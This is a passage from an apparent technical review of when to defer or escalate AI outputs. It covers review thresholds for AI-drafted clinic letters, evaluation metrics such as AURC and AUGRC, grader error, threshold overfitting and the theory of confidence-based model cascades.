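| Hand the letter over | $10$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Draft and review | $2+10(1-p)$ | 11 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Send unreviewed | $40(1-p)$ | 36 | 20 | 2 |

Handing over is best when $p$ is below 0.2, because a review would then usually end in a rewrite. Reviewing beats sending when $2+10(1-p)<40(1-p)$, which holds when $p$ is below about 0.933. So the clinic should hand over below 0.2, draft and review between 0.2 and 0.933, and send unreviewed above that. Most letters may well fall in the middle range. If review were impossible, the clinic should hand over below a single threshold of 0.75 and send above it.

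With a review time of $r$, a writing time of $t$ and damage of $d$, the thresholds are $r/t$ and $1-r/(d-t)$. They move closer together as review time increases, and meet at 0.75 when review takes 7.5 minutes. Making drafts faster to check, for example by linking each dose to the patient's record, therefore widens the middle zone between them even if the drafts are no better.

Real reviewers miss some faults. If they catch only 80%, a draft with a fault takes $0.8\times10+0.2\times40=16$ minutes on average after the review, instead of 10. The middle zone shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.917. The lower threshold moves much further than the upper one because reviewers miss the most faults among drafts that are probably bad. This calculation still assumes that the clinician has time for every review and writes perfect letters herself.

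A reviewer can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, a share $e$ of drafts contain a fault, and finding one takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, so the chance of missing it after $V$ minutes is $e_V=\exp(-V/\kappa)$. Another minute of checking finds roughly $e\,e_V/\kappa$ more faults, and each one found saves the damage $d$ minus the repair time $t$. Checking should stop when that gain falls to one minute, which is when

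$$e\,e_V=\frac{\kappa}{d-t}.$$

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with a fault, and the right side doesn't depend on the model's error rate. With $\kappa=5$, $t=10$ and $d=600$, the share is 0.85%. If a better model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, the reviewer saves about 3.5 minutes per draft, but just as many faulty drafts go out. The share falls only once the model's error rate is below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking.

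That result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that it fails for other curves. His AI reviewer didn't behave this way either, since it checked everything or nothing in 96% of reviews where the prompt stated the true error rate.

The upper threshold is more dangerous to get wrong because nobody checks the letters above it. Under the standard statistical bound that Lijo uses, a clinic must check 44 independent letters of a given type and find no faults to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 15 are bad. For the 0.85% threshold, it must check 352.

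### When to review a long text

A person can review a longer document several times before it is finished. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask where to put a fixed number of reviews. Their loss is the shortfall in quality plus the effort of reading the draft at each review. They assume that reading takes more effort as the draft gets longer, and that the model drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone. Under these assumptions, they prove that the gaps between reviews should never shrink. Early reviews take less effort and guide everything the model writes afterwards.

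Luo and Ding tested six schedules on 40 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. One language model was given only a paper's title and abstract and wrote the related-work section in ten steps. A second model played the human, with the published section as its hidden target. It also judged the result, scoring it from 1 to 10 on coverage and factual accuracy. Luo and Ding repeated the scoring with the drafts in three random orders and took medians, which reduces the effect of order but not any preference the judge has for its own advice.

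Without any review, the average score was 3.93. Reviews after steps 1, 2 and 3 raised it to 4.86 and required reading 511 tokens. Reviews after steps 1, 4 and 9 raised it to 5.06 with 1,122 tokens read, and reviews after steps 7, 8 and 9 raised it to 5.05 with 1,797. By this measure, having some review helps a lot. The best and worst schedules with review differ by only 0.2 points, about one standard error, so the scores are weak evidence of which schedule produces the best text. Late review looks wasteful mainly because it requires more reading.

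The choice between the two best schedules also depends on how much reading a point of quality is worth. Reviewing after steps 1, 4 and 9 is better if a point is worth more than about 3,050 tokens of reading, and reviewing after the first three steps is better if it is worth less. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to choose a value above or below that threshold. Since no person took part, tokens are only a stand-in for minutes.

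In a second test, on ten web pages with a different model as both human and judge, the schedules' scores differed more. Reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74, and late reviews scored 6.58. But evenly spaced reviews scored 7.56, again within about one standard error of the best.

### Enjoyment and the wish for help

People may find a minute of writing different from a minute of checking. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to act as managers and assign projects to a worker or an AI system. For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the worker would be than the AI, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each participant made 63 choices, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weight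 of each factor in those choices.

On average, 3.46 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy. Participants gave unpleasant work more weight than pleasant work. About 3.0 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy when the worker would dislike the project, compared with about 4.1 when the worker would like it. Among 600 new participants, it took 2.96 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy for projects labelled low-stakes, 4.03 for medium-stakes and 6.11 for high-stakes.

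These were hypothetical choices by people recruited online, and the points have no natural unit, so a clinic can't copy the numbers into its utility. The choices do show that people who assign work care about something that accuracy, money and minutes don't measure. Suppose the clinicians find checking so dull that a minute of it counts as two. The review in the letter example then counts as 4 minutes, and the middle zone narrows from 0.2–0.933 to 0.4–0.867, so clinicians write more letters themselves and more drafts go out unread.

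Given the same choices, language models weighed enjoyment and accuracy differently from people. At high stakes, 11 of the 21 models that Collins and colleagues tested required more than 20 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. A clinic that lets a language model allocate work has therefore also chosen how to weigh enjoyment against accuracy, probably without checking that weighting.

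If users are asked for their weights, their answers may not match their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, effort, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and, for each pair, chose the email they would rather have AI draft. Across the scenarios, effort correlated at about 0.6 with how strongly people wanted help, and urgency at about zero. But when the participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first.

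Lai and colleagues then used the factors to predict the 750 choices. Weights based on the stated ranking predicted 57.7% correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on the choices themselves 61.3%, though this last set had the advantage of being derived from the same choices it predicted. They call the result a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. The average stated ranks of urgency and effort were almost tied, at 2.06 and 2.18, and no method did much better than the 55.2% from always guessing the more common answer. Still, asking users "When would you like help?" on a settings page may produce a worse deferral rule than having no settings page. The participants never received a draft, so the study measures when people want help rather than when help improves the email.

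### Who sets the weights?

Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid it. In their medical diagnosis example, they multiply an average malpractice payout of \$500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a suit. They report a result of about \$1,000, but their inputs give \$333. A threefold discrepancy is enough to move a threshold, but the larger problem is that the calculation leaves out harm to patients who never sue.

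Lijo reports the break-even cost instead of choosing a cost, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes. This is more honest than using a default weight, but a deployed system needs a set cost to decide whether to hand over the letter, show it to a reviewer or send it. Bansal and colleagues warn that if designers underestimate the cost of mistakes, a system that optimises team utility can still make serious ones.

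Observed choices can't settle the matter either, because they reflect only what matters to the person choosing. In the letter example, the 40 minutes of damage may include 25 that fall on patients and other clinics. If the first clinic counts only its own 15, the upper threshold drops from 0.933 to 0.6. The system will then be working perfectly by the clinic's own measure, even though the clinic sends out unread letters that have almost a 40% chance of being bad.

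## How is the quality of deferral measured?

A clinic that has decided how serious each kind of mistake is can evaluate a deferral rule at a single threshold. Researchers who develop confidence scores rarely have this information, because the same score may be used in a clinic, a law firm or a shop. They therefore want a measure that covers every threshold, and most start from the risk-coverage curve.

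### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the test answers are added one at a time, from most to least confident. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers five questions, and the answers in that order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risk is then 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 as coverage rises from 20% to 100%.

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these numbers. If $E_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ most confident of $n$ answers, then

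$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k},$$

which is 0.197 here. Lower is better.

A model that makes many mistakes has a high AURC even if its confidence score ranks its answers very well. The excess AURC (E-AURC) is meant to correct for this by subtracting the area for an ideal ranking of the same answers. With the three right answers first, the area would be 0.13, so the excess is 0.067. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that some of the excess may be impossible to remove. If competent clinicians would split evenly on a question, no score can predict whether the model's answer will match the recorded one.

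E-AURC also corrects only partly for the model's accuracy. On a large test set, a random confidence score has an E-AURC of $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. This is 0.31 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, although both scores are equally useless. E-AURC is therefore safest for comparing confidence scores on the same set of answers.

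### Why one confident error can dominate

If the first wrong answer moves from third place to the top, the order becomes wrong, right, right, right, wrong. AURC rises from 0.197 to 0.497, although the model's accuracy is unchanged.

The jump comes from the small denominators at the left of the curve. An error in first place adds 1 to the first selective risk, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third. In this example, an error adds 0.457 to AURC from first place, 0.157 from third and 0.04 from last. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights for unlimited data. An error with a higher confidence score than a fraction $G$ of all answers has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. This weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1.

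Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weighting is a mistake. Selective risk is the right measure for a patient who has already received an answer from the model, but an average over thresholds should describe any incoming query, including those the system would defer. They therefore divide the number of errors among the queries the model answers by all $n$ queries instead of by the $k$ it answers. The area under this generalized risk curve is called AUGRC.

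For the original order, the generalized risk is 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.12. Moving the wrong answer to the top raises the area to 0.20. That move multiplied AURC by 2.5 but multiplies this area by only about 1.7, because moving an error up one place always adds the same amount to the area.

AUGRC also has a closed form. Let AUROC be the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

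$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

The original order ranks five of the six right-wrong pairs correctly, so AUROC is 5/6 and the formula gives 0.04 + 0.08. After the move, AUROC is 1/2 and the formula gives 0.12 + 0.08. The second term depends only on accuracy, and the first falls as the ranking improves. AURC, by contrast, can be worse even when accuracy and AUROC are both higher, as Traub and colleagues found when comparing two systems on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Most of the harm to the more accurate system's AURC came from a handful of its 446 errors, and its most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

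The choice of measure often affects which confidence score ranks best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. AURC's weights come from averaging fractions, and nobody chose them to match the harm a mistake does, though there is a case for weighting confident errors heavily, since a cautious system gives mostly confident answers. A clinic whose model will answer between 60% and 80% of queries and defer the rest should compare scores over that part of the curve instead of using either area.

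AURC is still widely used. Zhou and colleagues call it the leading measure for selective classifiers and use it as a training loss. Rabanser and Papernot report E-AURC, as does *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026).

### Ranking, calibration and hitting a target

All three areas depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave them unchanged but ruin the calibration. Calibration still matters when the threshold is set from costs, as in Chow's rule.

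Temperature scaling, the most common way to repair calibration, divides the network's raw scores by a constant $T$ before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two options, this doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the top 70% contains the same answers as before and the risk-coverage curve is identical.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by top probability. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another has 0.51 and 0.49 with almost nothing on the third option. At $T=2$, the first question's top probability falls to 0.48 while the second's stays at about 0.50, so the second now ranks higher. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but barely changed E-AURC. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced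 E-AURC the most, because it adds new information about which answers are doubtful.

A clinic may have a simpler requirement, such as that no more than 5% of the answers it sends out are wrong. It can take a set of marked answers, find the loosest threshold at which at most 5% of the kept answers are wrong, and use that threshold from then on. Phillips and colleagues measure how well this works with target calibration error:

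$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, and $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ is the selective risk on new questions at the threshold tuned for that target. If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% lead to error rates of 9%, 11% and 14%, the target calibration error is 2 percentage points. The measure also penalizes error rates below the target. It does not account for coverage, so a system that meets its targets by keeping 2% of the queries scores very well.

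A good AUROC does not guarantee that a strict error-rate target can be met. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers tie for the highest score and 72 of them are wrong. If the other 400 are all wrong, AUROC is 0.92, counting a tie as half. But no threshold brings the error rate below 12%, and choosing at random among the tied answers doesn't lower the expected rate.

Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in small language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. To compute one of their scores, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how evenly the samples spread over the groups. Semantic entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing. For the model Qwen3 4B on general-knowledge questions, many right answers and many wrong ones had a semantic entropy of zero, although AUROC was 0.844. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy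 score could reduce the error rate to 15% without losing nearly all coverage.

They then added a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal representation of the question to predict whether the answer will be right. The combined score usually lowered both E-AURC and target calibration error. On the hardest dataset, a set of medical exam questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably reduce target calibration error, probably because the probe was poorly calibrated there.

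### Accuracy against cost in a cascade

In a cascade, every query gets an answer, so the final accuracy matters more than the selective risk. Researchers plot this accuracy against either the average cost or the escalation rate, which is the share of queries that go to the large model.

Suppose the small model is right on 70% of queries and the large one on 85%. Both are right on 65%, only the small one on 5%, only the large one on 20%, and neither on 10%. Escalating 30% of the queries at random gives an accuracy of 74.5%, and accuracy rises linearly from 70% to 85% as the share escalated at random goes from none to all. An oracle that knows every outcome would escalate only the 20% that the large model alone gets right, and would reach 90%, which is better than the large model by itself. If deferring by a confidence score reaches 80% when 30% of queries are escalated, that is 5.5 of the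 15.5 points between random escalation and the oracle.

Many reports compare the cascade only with the large model, which makes the confidence score look better than it is. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cascade that grades other models' output. Its first stage, Jev, is a decision model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The cascade escalated 23% of the items to GPT-6 and scored 90.2%, against 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, at a third of the fee. Random escalation with the same total spending scored 89.0%. The comparison matches spending rather than the number of calls because GPT-6's fee varies from item to item. The confidence score therefore added 1.2 points, and the cascade would have kept most of its accuracy without it.

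Sometimes a deferral score is almost no better than chance at choosing which items to escalate. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the first stage agreed with the strong judge on only 34% to 66% of items, and the chosen threshold escalated at least 92% of all items. Random escalation at the same rate did about as well.

A score can fail to beat random escalation even if it detects the small model's errors, because the large model may fail on the same queries. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, splits the gain over random escalation into two AUROC terms. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain works out as

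$$a_S(1-a_S)\big(\text{AUROC}_S-\tfrac12\big)-a_L(1-a_L)\big(\text{AUROC}_L-\tfrac12\big)$$

where $a_S$ and $a_L$ are the two models' accuracies. Both AUROCs use the small model's confidence score, but the first measures how well it separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the second does the same for the large model's answers. With the accuracies above and an $\text{AUROC}_S$ of 0.8, the average gain is 6.3 points if the score carries no information about the large model's errors. If $\text{AUROC}_L$ is 0.75 because both models struggle with the same questions, the gain halves to 3.1 points.

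Beating the large model itself is harder. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, replayed cascades that put Jev first and one of three inexpensive language models second. The task was to decide whether, or how well, a text meets each criterion of a rubric, on nine test sets with human labels. The cascade and its second stage give the same verdict on everything that Jev defers. The difference in their accuracy is therefore

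$$s_{\text{kept}}\big(a^{\text{kept}}_{\text{Jev}}-a^{\text{kept}}_{\text{second}}\big),$$

where $s_{\text{kept}}$ is the share of verdicts that Jev keeps and the other two terms are the accuracies on that share. On one set of assistant replies, the second stage, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was much better on the 51 verdicts that Jev deferred. It alone was right on 16 of them, and Jev alone on one. But Gemini was also slightly better on the 301 that Jev kept, so the cascade scored 52.8% and Gemini alone 54.3%.

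### When the grader makes mistakes

Every measure so far requires knowing which answers are right. A program can compare a short answer with a reference, but exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A language model can instead check whether two answers imply each other, or judge a longer text against a source or rubric. People can do the same, but slowly, and all of these graders make mistakes.

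Suppose a grader marks a share $f$ of right answers as wrong and a share $m$ of wrong answers as right. If its mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, a true selective risk of $R$ appears as

$$R_{\text{measured}} = f+(1-f-m)R .$$

The measured curve is a squashed copy of the true one, and it can't fall below $f$.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values from judges that had to decide whether a response contradicted its source or went beyond it. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound responses), at about 82.7%. But gpt-6-sol flagged 28.8% of the sound responses and missed 5.9% of the faulty ones, while the Decider flagged 3.2% and missed 31.5%.

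| True selective risk | Measured by gpt-6-sol | Measured by the Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 6% |
| 40% | 55% | 29% |

A clinic that used gpt-6-sol as its grader would conclude that it could never meet a 5% target. If it used the Decider, it would think its riskiest settings were much safer than they are. Both distortions are linear, so two confidence scores for the same answers would still rank in the same order. If people grade a sample to find $f$ and $m$, the clinic can also solve the equation for the true risk.

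That correction fails when the grader's mistakes depend on confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven test sets, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, against about 50% if the errors had been independent. A grader similar to the model it grades may therefore miss a cascade's most confident errors. In the five-answer example with the wrong answer ranked first, missing that one error cuts AURC from 0.497 to 0.04. AUGRC falls from 0.20 to 0.02, so using it instead doesn't solve the problem.

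Human labels have their own errors. On six of Rao and Callison-Burch's test sets, a single rater matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51% to 73% of the time. On a set of learners' essays, almost half of the averages fell exactly between two levels. The study rounded these up, and the Decider's grades were on average 0.46 levels below the resulting labels. Rounding down would have made its average error almost zero.

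AURC weights confident errors most, and raters disagree especially often on the texts where these errors occur. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on the sets with several raters, only 10 had unanimous labels. Some of the other 62 may be reasonable verdicts on texts that people disagree about.

### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

A cascade has at least one threshold to set. If researchers try many thresholds on the test set and report the best, the result is partly luck. Suppose a test has 200 items and the cascade and the large model differ in correctness on 10% of them. The standard error of the gap between their accuracies is then about 2.2 points, which is as large as many of the gains that papers report. Choosing the threshold that defers least often while still "matching" the large model therefore favours thresholds whose measured accuracy was raised by chance.

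Rao and Callison-Burch measured this effect. They first chose each threshold on the same verdicts they scored. They then split each test set randomly in half 50 times. Each time, they chose the threshold, the second-stage judge and the best single judge on one half and scored the other. The table shows the cascade's lead over the best single judge, in percentage points, on six of the nine sets.

| Texts | Threshold set in hindsight | Threshold set on the other half |
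|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot replies | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Chat about a persona | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Assistant replies | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Long answers to questions | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chat about a topic | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Single dialogue turns | −5.2 | −7.3 |

The lead fell by an average of 0.8 points across the nine sets, and on two of them a gain became a loss. Part of the fall may come from choosing with only half the data, since some halves contained as few as 12 texts.

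On these same six sets, a cascade with its threshold chosen in hindsight matched the accuracy of the best language-model judge at 10% to 59% of the judge's cost. When the threshold was chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the cascade matched the judge on only 46% to 64% of the held-out halves, roughly what one would expect if it were about as accurate as the judge. Its accuracy was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on average, and it cost 16% to 48% as much. Most of the saving therefore remained on held-out data, but the cascade did not reliably match the judge's accuracy. The costs are estimates that assume each deferred verdict costs the average amount, and uncertain items may be longer.

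Choosing the threshold on the evaluation data doesn't always inflate a cascade's results so much. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a cascade for educational assessment that also chose its threshold this way, taking the cheapest one that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses the threshold on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, found negligible inflation. The tolerance may have helped, since a threshold that only has to come close to the large model's kappa depends less on luck than one that has to match it exactly.

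Trying more settings raises the risk that the best one did well by luck. Liu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of deferral rates in a three-stage cascade, and they call the best one an optimistic estimate because they chose it on the same items they used to score it. They use cross-validation to check whether the choice was lucky, and they defer the same number of items at random to check whether the confidence score helps. A cascade can pass one check and fail the other, so a cost-quality curve needs both.

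## When is a confidence threshold enough?

The optimal rule defers a query when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the price of the call. A confidence threshold uses only the small model's chance. Most cascades use a threshold anyway, because running the large model on every query to see how well it does would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when a threshold performs as well as the optimal rule.

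A confidence threshold is enough when ranking queries by the small model's confidence, lowest first, puts them in the same order as ranking them by the gain from deferring, highest first. Suppose the small model is right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on three of the clinic's questions, and the large model with probability 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95. The gains from deferring are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the two orders match and a threshold does as well as the optimal rule at every deferral rate. If the clinic also receives a question about a rash that the patient describes in five words, and both models are right on it with probability 0.3, a threshold defers that question first even though deferring it gains nothing.

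In general, a threshold on the small model's true chance of being right is optimal if ranking queries by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the large model's. The two orders match if the large model's accuracy rises with the small model's but more slowly, as on the first three questions, so the large model doesn't have to be perfect or equally accurate on every query. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a wrong decision increases the expected loss only by the difference between the gain from deferring and the fee. Mistakes on borderline queries therefore do little harm, which probably helps explain why plain thresholds so often work well.

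### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

The two orders differ when the large model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues built an ImageNet cascade in which the first network was trained on all the classes, and the second on every dog picture and a varying share of the others. When the second network was trained on all the other pictures too, taking its confidence into account barely improved on a threshold on the first network's confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the improvement was large, because the threshold kept sending it pictures of things other than dogs.

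That comparison ran the second network on every image, which a real cascade is meant to avoid. A practical rule has to use the first network's output to predict the gain from deferring. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a very small network to do this from the first network's class probabilities, using held-out images. In one version, its target was 1 if only the second network was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. This post-hoc rule learned to defer mainly dog pictures and beat the threshold, especially when the cascade deferred few images.

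Noisy labels also make a confidence threshold waste deferrals. A second experiment assigned random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. No model can predict a random label, so both networks did badly on these classes and had low confidence. The threshold deferred these images first, although the second network was no better at classifying them. The learned rules did not defer the images that both networks were most likely to get wrong. They deferred others instead, which gave higher accuracy than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates.

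In the third setting, the data changes between training and use. Both networks trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 50 or 75 of the classes had 50 images each instead of 500, and the test set had the same number of images from every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and the learned rules deferred images from those classes to it.

Learned rules can fail too. If the large model is close to the best possible predictor, the small model's confidence already estimates the large model's chance of being right, so there is little left to learn. If the large model's errors can't be predicted from the small model's output, the best prediction is a constant, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold again. A learned rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, one rule did well on its own training images but poorly on new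 ones, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

All of these experiments used image classifiers. In language model cascades, the large model is usually a generalist and often fails on the same queries as the small one, so deferring when the large model can't help, as with the rash question, is probably the more common problem.

### What a score's ordering is worth

Bouchard's identity splits the gain over random escalation into two AUROC terms. One measures how well the small model's confidence ranks its own answers, and the other measures how well the same confidence ranks the large model's answers.

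To see where the two terms come from, let $\rho$ be a query's rank by confidence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $U_S$ and $U_L$ be 1 if the small and large models are right and 0 if they are wrong. Now let the escalation rate run from 0 to 1. A query at rank $\rho$ goes to the large model for a share $1-\rho$ of these rates, whereas random escalation sends it half the time. It therefore adds $(U_L-U_S)(\tfrac12-\rho)$ to the average gain. Averaging over queries gives

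$$\text{gain}=\operatorname{Cov}(U_S,\rho)-\operatorname{Cov}(U_L,\rho),\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(U,\rho)=a(1-a)\big(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the model in question. The second equation holds because right answers rank higher than wrong ones by AUROC − ½ on average.

If the small model is 60% accurate and the large model is 80% accurate, and the confidence score predicts their correctness with AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, the gain is 0.24 × 0.3 − 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The gain would be 7.2 points if the score carried no information about whether the large model's answers were correct.

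A score that perfectly detects the small model's errors may still gain only 4 points. Suppose both models are right on 60% of queries, only the large one on 20%, and neither on 20%. If the score ranks the queries that neither model can answer lowest, those that only the large model can answer next, and the rest highest, both AUROCs are 1 and the gain is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. Swapping the two lower groups doubles the gain to 8 points, although the score detects the small model's errors equally well in both cases.

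### Two models or more?

Bouchard tested cascades built from a pool of eight language models, including Llama 3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, at May 2026 prices. The five benchmarks covered exam questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA), short factual questions (SimpleQA), mathematics (MATH) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each answer counted as right or wrong. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used a search on half the queries to choose the models and thresholds, then evaluated the resulting cascade on the other half. Bouchard repeated this on 50 random splits and for nine confidence scores.

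Averaged over budgets, two-model cascades beat the best single model within budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, depending on the score and the benchmark. This is a stricter test than the usual comparison with the most expensive model, since the real alternative to a cascade is often a mid-priced model.

With more than two models, the cascade has several thresholds that share a budget. Let $\tau_i$ be the threshold on model $i$'s score $s_i$. Among queries that reach model $i$ and score exactly $\tau_i$, let $m_i$ be the chance that model $i$ is right, $V_{i+1}$ the chance that the rest of the cascade would be right, and $W_{i+1}$ the cost of running the rest. Bouchard proves that at the best setting, unless a threshold is at an extreme,

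$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{i+1}-m_i]}{\mathbb{E}[W_{i+1}]}=\lambda$$

with the same $\lambda$ at every threshold. Suppose that 100 more escalations would cost 200 and add 10 right answers at the first threshold, but cost 1,000 and add 12 at the second. Cancelling 100 escalations at the second threshold loses 12 right answers and pays for 500 at the first, which could add nearly 50. The trade stops being worthwhile when the two ratios are equal, because each further escalation at the first threshold involves a more confident answer and usually gains less.

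In a two-model cascade, the condition holds when the large model's accuracy on queries at the threshold exceeds the small model's by $\lambda$ times the large model's price. The best threshold therefore depends on the large model even though the confidence score doesn't. The condition isn't always sufficient, but a simple search based on it came within 0.12 points of exhaustive search on the test queries.

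Allowing more than two models in a cascade rarely helped. Bouchard compared cascades of up to three, four and five models with cascades of up to two, for every score and benchmark. In 118 of 135 comparisons, the higher limit did not improve accuracy, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Overfitting explains part of this, since a longer cascade has more settings to choose. But when Bouchard chose and scored the cascades on the same queries, which removes the loss from overfitting, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on at least four of the five benchmarks.

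Better scores might change this, depending on what they measure. Bouchard simulated scores that rank each model's right answers above its wrong ones 90% of the time (an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores). A third model then added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four benchmarks. When Bouchard kept the AUROC at 0.9 but made the scores reflect how many of the other models failed on the query, the third model no longer helped. On MATH, the first score's AUROC for the later models' answers rose from 0.67 to 0.93, and the score went from 3.9 points better than random escalation to 1.1 points worse.

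### Training the score on the gain

If shared difficulty is the problem, the obvious remedy is to train the score to predict the gain instead of the small model's correctness. Four of Bouchard's nine scores test this remedy. Two use token probabilities as inputs, and two use an embedding of the query and the small model's answer. For each kind of input, one score was trained to predict the small model's correctness, and the other to predict the gain, which is the next model's correctness minus the small model's. The other five scores are computed from token probabilities without training. One is the average gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely token.

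The table shows how many percentage points each two-model cascade gained over the best single model.

| Benchmark | Best untrained score | Token probabilities, trained on correctness | Token probabilities, trained on gain | Embedding, trained on correctness | Embedding, trained on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
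| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

An untrained score does best on MMLU and SimpleQA, and the embedding trained on the gain does best on the other three benchmarks. The embedding never leads the best untrained score by more than 0.7 points, although the first column gives the untrained scores an advantage by reporting the best of five, chosen after the results were known.

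The effect of the training target is clearer. With embeddings as input, predicting the gain instead of correctness adds 1.3 to 2.7 points on every benchmark except MMLU, but with token probabilities it adds at most 0.6. The difference is probably because embeddings contain information about the query's subject, which helps predict where the large model will fail, while the small model's token probabilities mostly reflect its own uncertainty. The optimal rule is therefore a good guide to what a trained score should predict, but a trained score is only worth using if it outperforms a strong untrained one.

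The embedding scores were also trained on few examples, between 527 and 999 queries depending on the benchmark. The score trained on the gain did worse on every benchmark in cascades of up to three models than in cascades of two, with a drop of 2.24 points on SimpleQA. This looks like the overfitting that Jitkrittum and colleagues saw with images.

### When no threshold pays

A cascade can also fail because its small model is too expensive or too inaccurate for any threshold to be worthwhile. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, derives when this happens. It is a position paper with no experiments, but the algebra is short. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of running the small model divided by the cost of running the large one, and $e$ the share of queries that the cascade escalates. The cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the large model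 only if $\kappa+e<1$. It must also keep its error rate within some tolerance of the large model's. If $e_q$ is the smallest escalation rate at which the score can achieve that, a worthwhile threshold exists exactly when

$$\kappa<1-e_q .$$

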